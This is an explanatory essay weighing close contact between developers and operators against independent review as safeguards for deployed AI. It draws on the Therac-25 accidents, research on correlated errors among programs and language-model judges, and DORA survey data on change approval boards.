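# Does Close Contact Between AI Developers and Operators Make Deployed AI Safer, or Weaken Independent Review?

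## What do close contact and independent review mean?

Faults in a computer system are usually found in one of two ways. Users notice something wrong and tell the builders, or someone who had no part in building the system examines it and finds the fault first. Companies and armies that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) have invested in the first way by putting engineers in daily contact with users, so that complaints can lead to repairs within days. Aviation, medicine and other industries where faults can kill people have long required the second. Whether close contact makes deployed AI safer or weakens independent review depends partly on what the two terms mean.

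The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows what can happen when both safeguards fail. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began selling it in late 1982. The machine treated tumours with electrons or X-rays, and its computer did much of the safety work that separate hardware had done on earlier models. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) established from lawsuits, company letters and regulators' files that the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them died as a result. A normal single dose is about 200 rads, but one man in Tyler, Texas, received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second.

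Reports reached AECL early. In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist then asked AECL whether the machine could fire its beam without spreading it. Three days later the company's engineers told him it could not. After a burn at Hamilton, Ontario, the next month, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at a clinic in Yakima, Washington, believed that figure, which is one reason they did not suspect the machine when a patient developed striped burns. AECL sent the clinic two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere.

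No one outside the company had caught the faults before the machine went on sale, either. A single programmer wrote the software over several years. AECL excluded programming errors from its March 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had already reduced them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a notification that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. The software had no documented outside review. When hospitals pressed AECL about this in 1987, its quality assurance manager said that two outside experts had reviewed the software, but he could not name them.

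Fritz Hager, a hospital physicist, identified the first software fault after a second overdose at Tyler in April 1986. He sat with the operator and repeated what she had done until the same error message appeared. She had typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within the roughly eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the program had already passed the step that registered changes, so the machine could combine the beam settings for one treatment with the equipment position for the other. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the operator had to type fast.

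AECL had once acted on a complaint from operators, and the resulting change figured in several of the accidents. Before the first machine left for a hospital, operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so the company changed the software to let them copy data they had already entered by pressing the return key repeatedly. Leveson and Turner warn against singling out one cause. The older Therac-20 had the same software error as the Tyler machine, but there the error only blew fuses because separate hardware circuits stopped the beam. Such circuits might have saved the Tyler patients even without better contact or outside review.

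### The people involved and the contact between them

AECL was the *developer*, the person or organisation that builds and changes a system. The hospitals and their technicians were *operators*, who use the system and act on its output. The patients were *affected outsiders*, people whom a system can harm although they neither build nor operate it. Other examples are a civilian near a military target and the owner of a website that somebody else's AI agent visits. The distinction matters because an operator tells the developer only what the operator believes. In Marietta the patient was right, and the operator dismissed her before the developer did.

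Fields use different terms for developers and operators. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, note that the European Union's AI Act uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", and that an "operator" under the Act may be both at once. Writing about AI in decisions to go to war, they add another group, integrators, who fit a system into an existing organisation and translate between its developers and users. They caution against merging the groups, because when integrators are overlooked, people tend to blame every failure on either the design or the user.

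*Close contact* is an arrangement in which developers hear from operators directly and can change the running system within hours, days or weeks. Both conditions are necessary. AECL, for example, answered the Georgia physicist quickly, in three days, but made no changes to the system.

Software companies made close contact routine through DevOps, which joins development (writing software) to operations (keeping it running). Previously, one department wrote a program and another ran it. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, described this in a 2006 interview, ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, as throwing software over a wall and then forgetting about it. Amazon's rule was "You build it, you run it". The team that designed and wrote a service also operated it and heard from its customers, and many employees had to spend time every two years answering customers' calls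 and emails. Atlassian's *Incident management for high-velocity teams* dates the wider shift from that interview. According to a blog from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the old division hid problems from both departments, because operations staff covered them up with quick fixes and developers who had this safety net held themselves to a lower standard. These are companies' accounts of their own methods and include no measurements, though the mechanism they describe is plausible enough.

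Contact is closer still when a developer sends an *embedded engineer*, also called a field service or forward-deployed engineer, to work beside the operators. The data company Palantir popularised the forward-deployed kind, according to eWeek's *Why Forward-Deployed Engineers Are in High Demand*. Engineers have also worked beside soldiers in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance imagery with AI. In May OpenAI (2026) launched a separate company for this work, with more than $4 billion of initial investment and about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from a firm it had agreed to buy. Their job is to design, build, test and deploy systems inside the customer's organisation. The same people therefore build and test the system, which an older tradition is meant to prevent.

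### Separation of duties

*Separation of duties* is a rule that no one person or team may both make a change and approve it. It comes from accounting, where one employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third pays the invoice, so that nobody acting alone can order from an invented supplier and pocket the money. In a 1987 paper, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, made the rule a principle of computer security. They argued that businesses care less about secrecy, the main concern of military security, than about whether their records are correct. Computer security specialists held a meeting in response to the paper that October, which led to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

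Under one of Clark and Wilson's rules, anyone who writes or certifies a program that alters a company's records should not also be able to run it on live data. The DevOps principle "You build it, you run it" is close to the opposite.

The rule serves two purposes that people often confuse. The first is to prevent misconduct, which requires only that the second person has no share in the scheme. A clerk who matches invoices to deliveries can stop a fraud without knowing anything about the goods. The second is to catch honest errors, and a second signature does little to catch them unless the person signing understands the work and examines it. A manager who approves forty software changes in an afternoon satisfies the rule and may still make embezzlement harder, but will catch few bugs. This may partly explain why DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams, found no evidence that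 formal outside approval reduced failed releases. A colleague on the same team is more likely to spot a mistake but less able to resist pressure from a shared boss. The faults in the Therac-25's code were honest errors, so a rule against fraud would not have prevented them.

### Three kinds of independence

*Independent review* means a check by people who do not answer to the developer, are not rewarded for the release, and form their own judgement of the system. Those conditions correspond to the managerial, financial and technical independence in IEEE 1012, an engineering standard on verification (does the product match its specification?) and validation (does it do what its users need?). IEEE (1986) approved the first version and IEEE (2025) published the current one. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a 1993 study of the Space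 Shuttle's software, sets out what each kind requires:

- **Technical independence:** the reviewers took no part in development and work out their own understanding of the problem. They should also have their own testing tools, or put shared ones through extra tests, because a flaw in a common tool can hide the same error from both teams.
- **Managerial independence:** the reviewers belong to a separate organisation. They choose what to examine, how to examine it and which problems to raise, and ideally they report to the developers and to management at the same time.
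- **Financial independence:** someone outside the development organisation controls the reviewers' budget, so that a project under strain cannot divert the money or use it as a threat.

A reviewer can have one kind of independence and lack another. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director. But it was not financially independent, because the programme provided part of the money for its reviews. The US Navy went further with its Trident submarines by having one naval laboratory write the software and another, with separate managers and funds, review it.

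Independence alone gives a reviewer no power. After the Hamilton overdose, the clinic hired its own consultant, who recommended in September 1985 that AECL fit a device to check the position of the machine's turntable without relying on the computer. That November, Canada's radiation regulator asked for the same device and for certain malfunctions to stop treatment altogether. AECL did not fit the device. It still let operators continue treatment after those malfunctions, but reduced the number of times they could do so from five to three. In January 1987, a second patient at Yakima received a fatal overdose with the turntable in the wrong position.

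### How contact and review combine

Close contact is about how closely the developer and operator work together. A review is independent if the reviewer is separate from the people whose work is being reviewed, so an organisation can have close contact, independent review, both or neither. The Therac-25 case includes examples of most of these combinations.

| | No independent review | Independent review |
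|---|---|---|
| **Distant contact** | The Therac-25 in June 1985: AECL dismissed a hospital's question, and there was no documented outside review of the software | The FDA's review of AECL's repair plan in 1986: regulator and company exchanged letters while hospitals complained of incomplete information |
| **Close contact** | An Amazon service team in 2006, as Vogels described it: the team built and ran its service and heard from customers | The Therac-25 meeting of March 1987: AECL, the hospitals and the regulators agreed on repairs together, and the FDA kept the power to refuse them |

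Independent review at a distance was slow. The FDA asked AECL for a test plan in July 1986 and did not get one until November. The Yakima clinic was still waiting for changes when its second overdose happened, and an AECL manager said those changes would have prevented it. AECL's evasive answers caused much of the delay, so the episode is weaker evidence against regulators than it first appears.

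The meeting of March 1987 went better. Gordon Symonds, of the Canadian regulator, recalled that everyone reached a consensus in one day, but the FDA still made its approval conditional on final test results and an independent safety analysis. That analysis identified four potentially hazardous subsystems that the current repair plan did not cover. An FDA reviewer also noticed that AECL's test data, as recorded, showed that one of the repairs did not work; a technician had filled in the form wrongly. One meeting is much less than daily contact, but in this case meeting the manufacturer did not make the regulator too trusting.

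Operators could provide some independent review themselves. Hospital physicists did not answer to AECL, and a clinic in Vancouver had added its own safety lock, which AECL called redundant. But J.A. Rawlinson, a physicist at the Ontario Cancer Institute whom Leveson and Turner quote, doubted that review by hospitals was enough. Many hospitals tested the safety locks on a new machine, but few had the time or resources to assess the whole design, so Rawlinson proposed that an independent panel do it before a new type of machine came into use. Operators also have an interest in keeping a useful machine running, which patients may not share.

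So the two arrangements are not opposites by definition. Close contact can still weaken review in practice, by three routes.

The first is that the organisation removes the reviewer. Once complaints and repairs pass directly between operator and developer, an approval step looks like pure delay, and managers have a reason to drop it even if they don't intend to weaken oversight. A team of the kind Vogels described can work well from day to day without an outside reviewer. The risk is small for one of his examples, the service that shows a product's sales rank, but it would not be small for a machine that can deliver a lethal dose.

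Alternatively, the reviewer stays but joins the team. The National Academies describe an "embedded" form of review in which the reviewers work alongside the developers, use the same checklists, attend the same meetings and report to the same level of management. Findings reach the developers sooner this way. The US Air Force had found that the further a reviewer was from the team's daily work, the longer the findings took to arrive. But embedded reviewers are exposed to peer pressure, and may approve a bad group decision without realising they have done so.

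In the last route, the reviewer remains fully independent, but the system changes faster than anyone can review it. The FDA insisted that AECL repeat its rigorous tests after every change to the Therac-25's software, because a repair in one place can break something in another. AECL submitted its first repair plan in June 1986 and its final revision in July 1987. A developer releasing a new version every week would have released more than fifty in that time, and the FDA would have been approving software that hospitals no longer used.

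## Which errors does each arrangement catch?

Fritz Hager identified the Tyler fault because he could sit beside the operator and repeat what she did at her speed. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it without knowing how fast she worked. Close contact gives developers facts like this. Independent review gives them a reader who has not already accepted their assumptions, such as AECL's belief that testing had removed the programming errors. The two arrangements therefore tend to catch different errors. Close contact may let more errors through than independent review, but developers may repair each one within days instead of months.

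### Why operators see faults that developers cannot

Operators' knowledge is often hard to pass on. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, the management scholar Eric von Hippel (1994) called such information "sticky" and defined its stickiness as the cost of moving it, in a usable form, to the person who needs it. Some information is sticky because the people who have it cannot put it into words. Swimmers, for example, stay afloat partly by never emptying their lungs completely, but most are probably unaware of doing so. Information can also be sticky because the recipient lacks the background to use it.

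Faults arise mainly because nobody knows beforehand which facts will matter. One scientist explained that a replica of a gravity-wave detector might fail because the original builder forgot to mention that a technician weighed down the glued parts with a copy of *Physical Review*. Passing on know-how is also expensive, even between willing partners. In 26 international technology transfers studied by the economist David Teece, it accounted for 19% of project costs on average, and as much as 59%.

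Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, traced what this meant for two new machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. The factories had reported 27 problems serious enough to repair, of which 22 had surprised developers and users alike. Factory staff noticed all 22 first. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the study counted only problems that appeared after installation. The causes are more informative:

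- **The factory knew and the designers did not (5 problems).** The placing machine's camera failed on light yellow boards. The factory had sent the designers sample boards that happened to be green, and its staff did not mention other colours because they did not know it mattered.
- **The designers knew but missed the significance (10 problems).** They had tested the placing machine with adhesive tape because solder paste would have brought hazardous-material rules into the laboratory. In the factory, the mounds of paste pushed components sideways.
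- **The information did not exist yet (7 problems).** Five times, users who had worked with a machine wanted something different from it. Twice, engineers elsewhere in the factory changed something that affected it.

More conversation before installation might have prevented the five problems in which only the factory knew the relevant fact. It would probably have helped little with the ten in which the designers already had the information. An outside reviewer who asked why the laboratory was testing with tape might have helped more with those. No check before release could have caught the seven problems that arose from later changes, so they are the best argument for continuing contact after installation.

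Most of the mismatches that existed from the start were discovered within a month. Diagnosing them took longer because the evidence was in two places. Engineers moved between laboratory and factory about twice per problem, and up to seven times, driving two or three hours each way. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, concluded that engineers find different clues, ideas and resources in different settings. An embedded engineer avoids the drive to the factory, but may still need the equipment and colleagues in the laboratory.

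People also seem to notice a larger share of faults in AI services than in other software. According to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), people such as engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Part of the gap may close as the AI services mature, since nearly half of them were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from older tools.

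### What a second checker adds

Suppose a developer's own tests miss 20% of errors, and a reviewer of the same system also misses 20%. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the developer's, the reviewer overlooks a fifth of what the developer left behind, and 4% of all errors escape both. But two checkers often overlook the same errors. Such *correlated misses* make the second check worth less. When each checker misses a share m, the chance that both miss a given error is:

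m² + ρm(1 − m)

The m² term is the share of errors that both checkers would miss by chance alone. The other term is the covariance of their misses, which equals the correlation ρ (rho) multiplied by m(1 − m), the variance of each checker's misses. ρ is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checkers miss exactly the same errors. If each checker misses 20% of errors (m = 0.2), the share that escapes both is 4% at ρ = 0, 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 20% at ρ = 1. The reviewer therefore finds 40% of the errors that the developer missed at ρ = 0.5, compared with 80% at ρ = 0.

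Misses can correlate even if the checkers never speak to each other. Suppose half the errors are easy and both checkers catch them all, while the other half are hard and each checker misses 40%. Each checker still misses 20% overall. But 16% of the hard errors get past both, which is 8% of all errors, twice the 4% expected if their misses were unrelated. A reviewer with a separate manager and budget would do no better, because the difficulty lies in the system being checked.

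*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when an AI model reviews code from a model of the same family, the two together miss almost as many errors as either would alone. That is true only if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is close to 1.

### Do people who work separately make separate mistakes?

The best-known test studied people who wrote programs, not people who reviewed them. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then taking a majority vote of the outputs. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the A310's wing slats and flaps. The expected gain depended on the programs failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, tested that assumption.

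In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

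Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several shared faults. Knight and Leveson judged that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. They thought that some parts of the problem were harder, or that ordinary testing removes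 the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

The programs were short, solved a single problem, and were mostly written by people with less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The central result has since held up in a repeat with AI coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the next million tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

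Using a different supplier or programming language did not remove the overlap. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. A second opinion can therefore be useful even when it is far from independent.

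### How far do language models share errors?

Language models are a useful test because researchers can give hundreds of them the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes grew more similar as models improved.

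Later researchers measured the correlation between models acting as judges, which decide whether a label is right or which of two answers is better. They converted it into an effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the size of the panel and ρ is the correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators on the same datasets overlapped less, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check labels for online shopping, reported a similar loss of effective judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small open-weight models, whose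 weights anyone can download, with leading commercial ones.

The last column below shows the result of the earlier formula for a pair of such judges if each misses 20% of errors. It is only an illustration, because the judges assessed answers and labels rather than searching a system for faults.

| Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Share that two would both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
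| Ten, from five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 7.4% |
| Twenty-one (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 | 9.8% |
| Nine, from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 13.0% |

The three commercial models were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Choosing a different supplier made little difference, since errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's models. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models made far more errors, and a mixed panel of eleven models was slightly less accurate than the three commercial models alone.

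Model-written code shows the same pattern. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that gain. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is a problem for review because an operator is also unlikely to meet rare conditions in the first weeks of use.

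However, majority votes can understate what several checkers know. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions and the best single model was right on 90.5%, but for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. One reviewer's justified objection can be enough to stop a release even if the other reviewers disagree, provided somebody can tell it from the unjustified ones.

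Adding a reviewer that works differently appears to help more than adding another of the same kind. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 43% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 57%. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the study could not show whether the gain came from using a different reviewer or a better one. Song also excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

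The contrast is sharper between a language model and a program that applies fixed rules. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave both the same faulty scientific reports. A program that traced each number back to its source caught all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with their records. It caught none of 25 reports whose records contained the same false result, but the model flagged 23 of those. Of 140 faulty pieces of data, a rule-based program caught 92, the model caught 65, and the two together caught 112. Those counts imply a correlation of only about 0.07 between their misses.

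Dong also found that three families of models missed 57 of 110 defective programs on every reading, so adding more reviewers may not catch such errors. Two AI raters later judged that in 44 of the 57, the specification had not settled what the program should do. A reviewer who only compares a program with its specification can easily miss what the specification leaves out, but an operator may discover it while using the program for everyday work.

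### When does fast repair make up for more errors?

An *escaped error* is one that passes every check made before the system is used. How much harm it does depends partly on its *exposure time*, the time from its first effect in use until someone fixes it. A simple model of the total harm H is:

H = n · q · (F + d · T)

Here n is the number of errors before checking and q is the share that escape. Each escaped error does harm F when it first occurs and then harm d per day for an exposure time of T days.

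In an invented example, a system has 100 errors, each of which does one unit of harm a day once it appears. Under independent review, 4% of the errors get through review, as with two checkers whose misses are unrelated, but each repair takes 90 days because it also has to pass review. Under close contact, 12% get through, as with two checkers whose misses correlate at 0.5, but each repair takes three days.

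| Harm at first occurrence (F) | Total harm, independent review | Total harm, close contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 36 |
| 40.5 | 522 | 522 |
| 1,000 | 4,360 | 12,036 |

Close contact does ten times better than independent review when the first occurrence of a fault is harmless, and nearly three times worse when it is very harmful. The ranking changes at F = 40.5, where the first occurrence does as much harm as about 40 further days of the same fault. That number applies only to this example, but a more harmful first occurrence favors review whenever review lets fewer errors through and repairs them more slowly. Amazon's sales-rank fault belongs near the top of the table, and the Therac-25 belongs near the bottom because even a fast repair can't undo a lethal dose.

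The result also depends heavily on how independent the review is. If the reviewer's misses correlate with the developer's at 0.2, 7.2% of errors escape and the threshold rises from 40.5 to 127.5. At a correlation of 0.5, both arrangements let 12% through, and close contact is better at every value of F. In this model, slow approval is worth the wait only if the reviewer catches errors that the developer would miss.

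### What does the model leave out?

The formula assumes that every escaped error eventually reaches someone who can fix it. Von Hippel and Tyre's factory staff found faults because the machines stopped working properly, but a wrong answer that looks right has no such obvious symptom. Suppose a tenth of escaped errors go unreported for a year under either arrangement, while the rest take three or 90 days to repair as before. At F = 0 the total harm becomes 470 for both, and close contact's tenfold advantage disappears. Operators may also work around a fault without complaining. Users of the placing machine had learned to adjust positions with an obscure command several menus deep, and its designers could improve the command only because the users eventually asked.

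*Affected outsiders* usually have no way to reach the developer. In the factories, the people harmed by a fault could report it themselves. A patient, a civilian or a job applicant has to rely on an operator to notice the harm, believe it happened and want the fault fixed. The Marietta technician did not believe the patient, and in other cases the operator has no reason to notice the harm.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that ranked the same applicants and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms chose at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. But each firm would see only a reasonable shortlist, and none would have reason to contact the developer about the applicants left out.

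Close contact could make developers even more likely to neglect harm to outsiders, because those who hear from operators every day will probably fix what operators complain about. An independent reviewer can look for this harm before release, but only if that is part of the job. A reviewer assigned only to check the system against the operator's requirements may miss it too.

The formula does not fit slow harms either, because it starts from a first occurrence that someone could notice. If a radiation machine gave every patient slightly too low a dose, tumours might return years later, and no technician could trace any one of them to the machine. Measuring the beam directly would reveal the fault much sooner. Frequent conversations with operators add little in such cases, because the operators do not have the information either.

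The formula leaves out some drawbacks of checking, including false alarms and the benefits lost while a useful system waits for approval. In Dong's tests of ordinary code, eight readings by one model caught 30% of defective programs but also flagged 16% of correct ones. Twenty readings by three families of models caught 48% of defective programs and flagged 36% of correct ones. People have to examine those flags, and a team that sees many false ones may start to dismiss the valid ones.

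Finally, the formula treats the number of errors as fixed, although repairs can add new ones. In one of the factories, engineers slightly thinned the plastic coating on the circuit boards to solve an unrelated problem. The inspection machine's laser passed through the thinner coating and reflected off metal inside the board, which made its measurements unreliable. AECL's shortcut for entering treatment plans was also a quick response to operators. If one in five of the fast repairs in the invented example added a fault that reached users, close contact's 12 escaped errors would become 15. If reviewed repairs added none, the threshold at which independent review does better would fall from 40.5 to about 29.

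## Do software teams fail more often without outside approval?

Software teams probably don't fail more often without outside approval, if "fail" refers to the ordinary faults that teams notice and count. *External approval* means that someone outside the team that made a change must permit its release. Surveys of software workers have found no sign that it lowers the *change failure rate*, the share of releases that cause a fault needing a fix or a reversal. Records of more than a million changes at British financial firms also cast doubt on whether approval boards reduce failures. But neither source reveals much about rare disasters, and many of the boards rejected almost nothing.

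### How a change reaches users

In the traditional arrangement, a developer copies code out of a shared store, changes it and puts it back. Another employee, the change manager, then moves the new version onto the machines that customers use (Wolters Kluwer, 2024). A committee called the *change advisory board* gives permission for changes. The Government of British Columbia's *Change Management* says the change manager should chair it. A smaller emergency board, usually made up of some of the same people, handles urgent changes. Before either board reviews a change, the developers open a ticket, classify the change, complete a record and answer set questions about risk. Forrester's *The 3 Myths Of IT Change Management Are Holding You Back* notes a delay at each of these steps.

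Boards cannot study every change. The financial firms in the British records made an average of 35,000 changes each in 2019, according to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*. That is about 135 per working day. A board that spent ten minutes on each would need more than 22 hours a day, so it has to leave most changes to others or approve them with little review.

In peer review, a colleague, rather than a board, approves each change. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) recommends a version in which another member of the team must approve every change, either by writing it with the author or by reading it before it joins the main version of the program. Automated tests check each change for faults. Other automatic limits can block a change that a colleague has approved, for example if it would raise computing costs above a set amount. After release, monitoring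 software alerts the team to problems. In DORA's current guidance, the board's role is to coordinate teams, improve their methods and settle questions such as whether an earlier launch justifies a business risk.

The payment card industry's security standard and other rules require many companies to observe separation of duties. DORA takes this to mean that someone other than the author must approve each change. Peer review meets this requirement, and a log of who wrote and approved each change gives auditors evidence of it. Peer review also prevents a lone employee from releasing a fraudulent change. A stricter form of the rule bars a team from approving its own work, so peer review within the team does not satisfy it.

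The colleague at least knows the code, whereas DORA warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. A typical board therefore has managerial independence without much technical independence, and its failures are weak evidence about outside experts who test a system themselves.

### What did the DORA surveys find?

DORA grew out of the State of DevOps surveys of the early 2010s. It has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018, and Google Cloud sells the kinds of tools DORA's reports recommend. Survey respondents report how often their team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, how long it takes to restore service after a fault, and what share of releases fail. They also describe how their organisation approves changes.

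Jez Humble, who worked on the 2014 survey, wrote in Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014) that external approval slowed teams significantly "while doing almost nothing to improve stability". Humble, Nicole Forsgren and Gene Kim made the finding widely known in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, which drew on the surveys of 2014 to 2017, as Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* explains. Teams that needed external approval released less often and took longer to deliver changes and to restore service, but their change failure rate was neither higher nor lower.

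*Accelerate* concluded that external approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all". Its data showed only that external approval was no better at preventing failed releases. The argument that it is worse depends on its being linked to slower repair and slower delivery of new features. Slower repair does matter for safety, but slower delivery of new features may not.

*Chapter 7*, a set of anonymous study notes on the book, reports that surveyed teams with peer review or no approval process performed better than average, while teams that sent every change to an outside body performed worse. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant link with performance. That result does not count against a board that concentrates on dangerous changes, but the 2019 survey was less favourable. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to formally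 approve "significant changes" were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed releases.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly found that sending all changes to a board did not correlate with availability or change failure rate. Forrester mainly criticised organisations for applying heavy procedures to low-risk changes.

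### Do approval boards make releases riskier?

DORA proposed an explanation for how approval could do harm. Changes pile up while they wait for permission, so the team releases many at once. A large release is harder to understand and more likely to go wrong. When one goes wrong, the organisation often adds another layer of approval, which makes the next release even larger. DORA tested the first part of this explanation in 2019 and reported that the data supported it.

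The idea is plausible, but part of the effect comes from the way people count failures. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault. A team that releases 20 changes one at a time will have a change failure rate of 2%. If it holds them for a board meeting and releases them together, the chance that the release contains at least one fault is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The expected number of faults is 0.4 whether the team releases the 20 changes separately or together. The single large release has a failure rate more than 16 times as high, even though the code is no worse. The real disadvantages of a large batch are that changes can interfere with one another and that the team has 20 possible causes to investigate when something breaks.

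If boards lead to larger batches, teams with boards should report more failed releases, because a release with more changes is more likely to fail even when each change is no riskier. *Accelerate* found no correlation between boards and the failure rate. Perhaps the boards, or the preparation they require, prevented some faults, but the larger batches hid the benefit. Or perhaps the boards had little effect on batch size. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, because respondents reported failures per release, not per change.

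DORA's 2019 report describes its 2014 findings inconsistently. It first says that heavy approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean that heavier approval was associated with fewer failures. In the next paragraph, it cites the same 2014 data as showing no such benefit. Humble's summary from the time suggests that the second description is correct.

### How far can the surveys be trusted?

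The 2019 survey had almost 1,000 respondents. DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and its own contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that the sample probably leaves out organisations unfamiliar with DevOps. Respondents estimated their own teams' results, and people who had already chosen DevOps may have had a low opinion of approval boards.

Reverse causation is a more serious problem. DORA says organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If so, boards will be most common where releases were already going badly, and a board that helped a little could still look useless. DORA asked people about approval and performance at the same time, so it could not tell which came first. Following the same teams before and after they introduced or abolished a board would be more informative. The researchers explain that true experiments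 are rarely possible because companies will not give up profits to serve as a control group.

The questionnaire was also too coarse to detect small improvements. Respondents chose a band for their change failure rate, and the lowest band ran from 0 to 15%. If a board had reduced a team's failure rate from 12% to 3%, the team's answer would have stayed the same. In 2019 the median answer was in that band for three of DORA's four performance groups, which together made up nearly nine-tenths of the sample.

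The figure of 2.6 also needs careful interpretation because DORA grouped teams by speed as well as by failures. An approval process that slowed releases without affecting their quality could still push a team towards the bottom group.

Speed and reliability tended to go together in these surveys, which is DORA's main reason for thinking that teams need not trade one for the other. Low performers were an exception in Puppet and DORA's *2017 State of DevOps Report*. They had started releasing faster than the year before, but they also reported more failures and slower recovery. The researchers suspected that these teams had neglected quality under pressure to release quickly. Removing an approval board would not give such a team the tests and monitoring that fast teams depend on.

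The gap between the best and worst groups of 2019 also depends heavily on the measure. The table uses DORA's averages, except for low performers' time to restore service, which is corrected from 2,604 hours to 449. DORA calculated the higher figure by counting a month as 5,040 hours, instead of the 730 hours it used elsewhere in the same report.

| | Elite teams | Low performers |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | 1,460 | 7 |
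| Change failure rate | 7.5% | 53% |
| Failed releases per year | 110 | 4 |
| Time to restore service | 1 hour | 449 hours |
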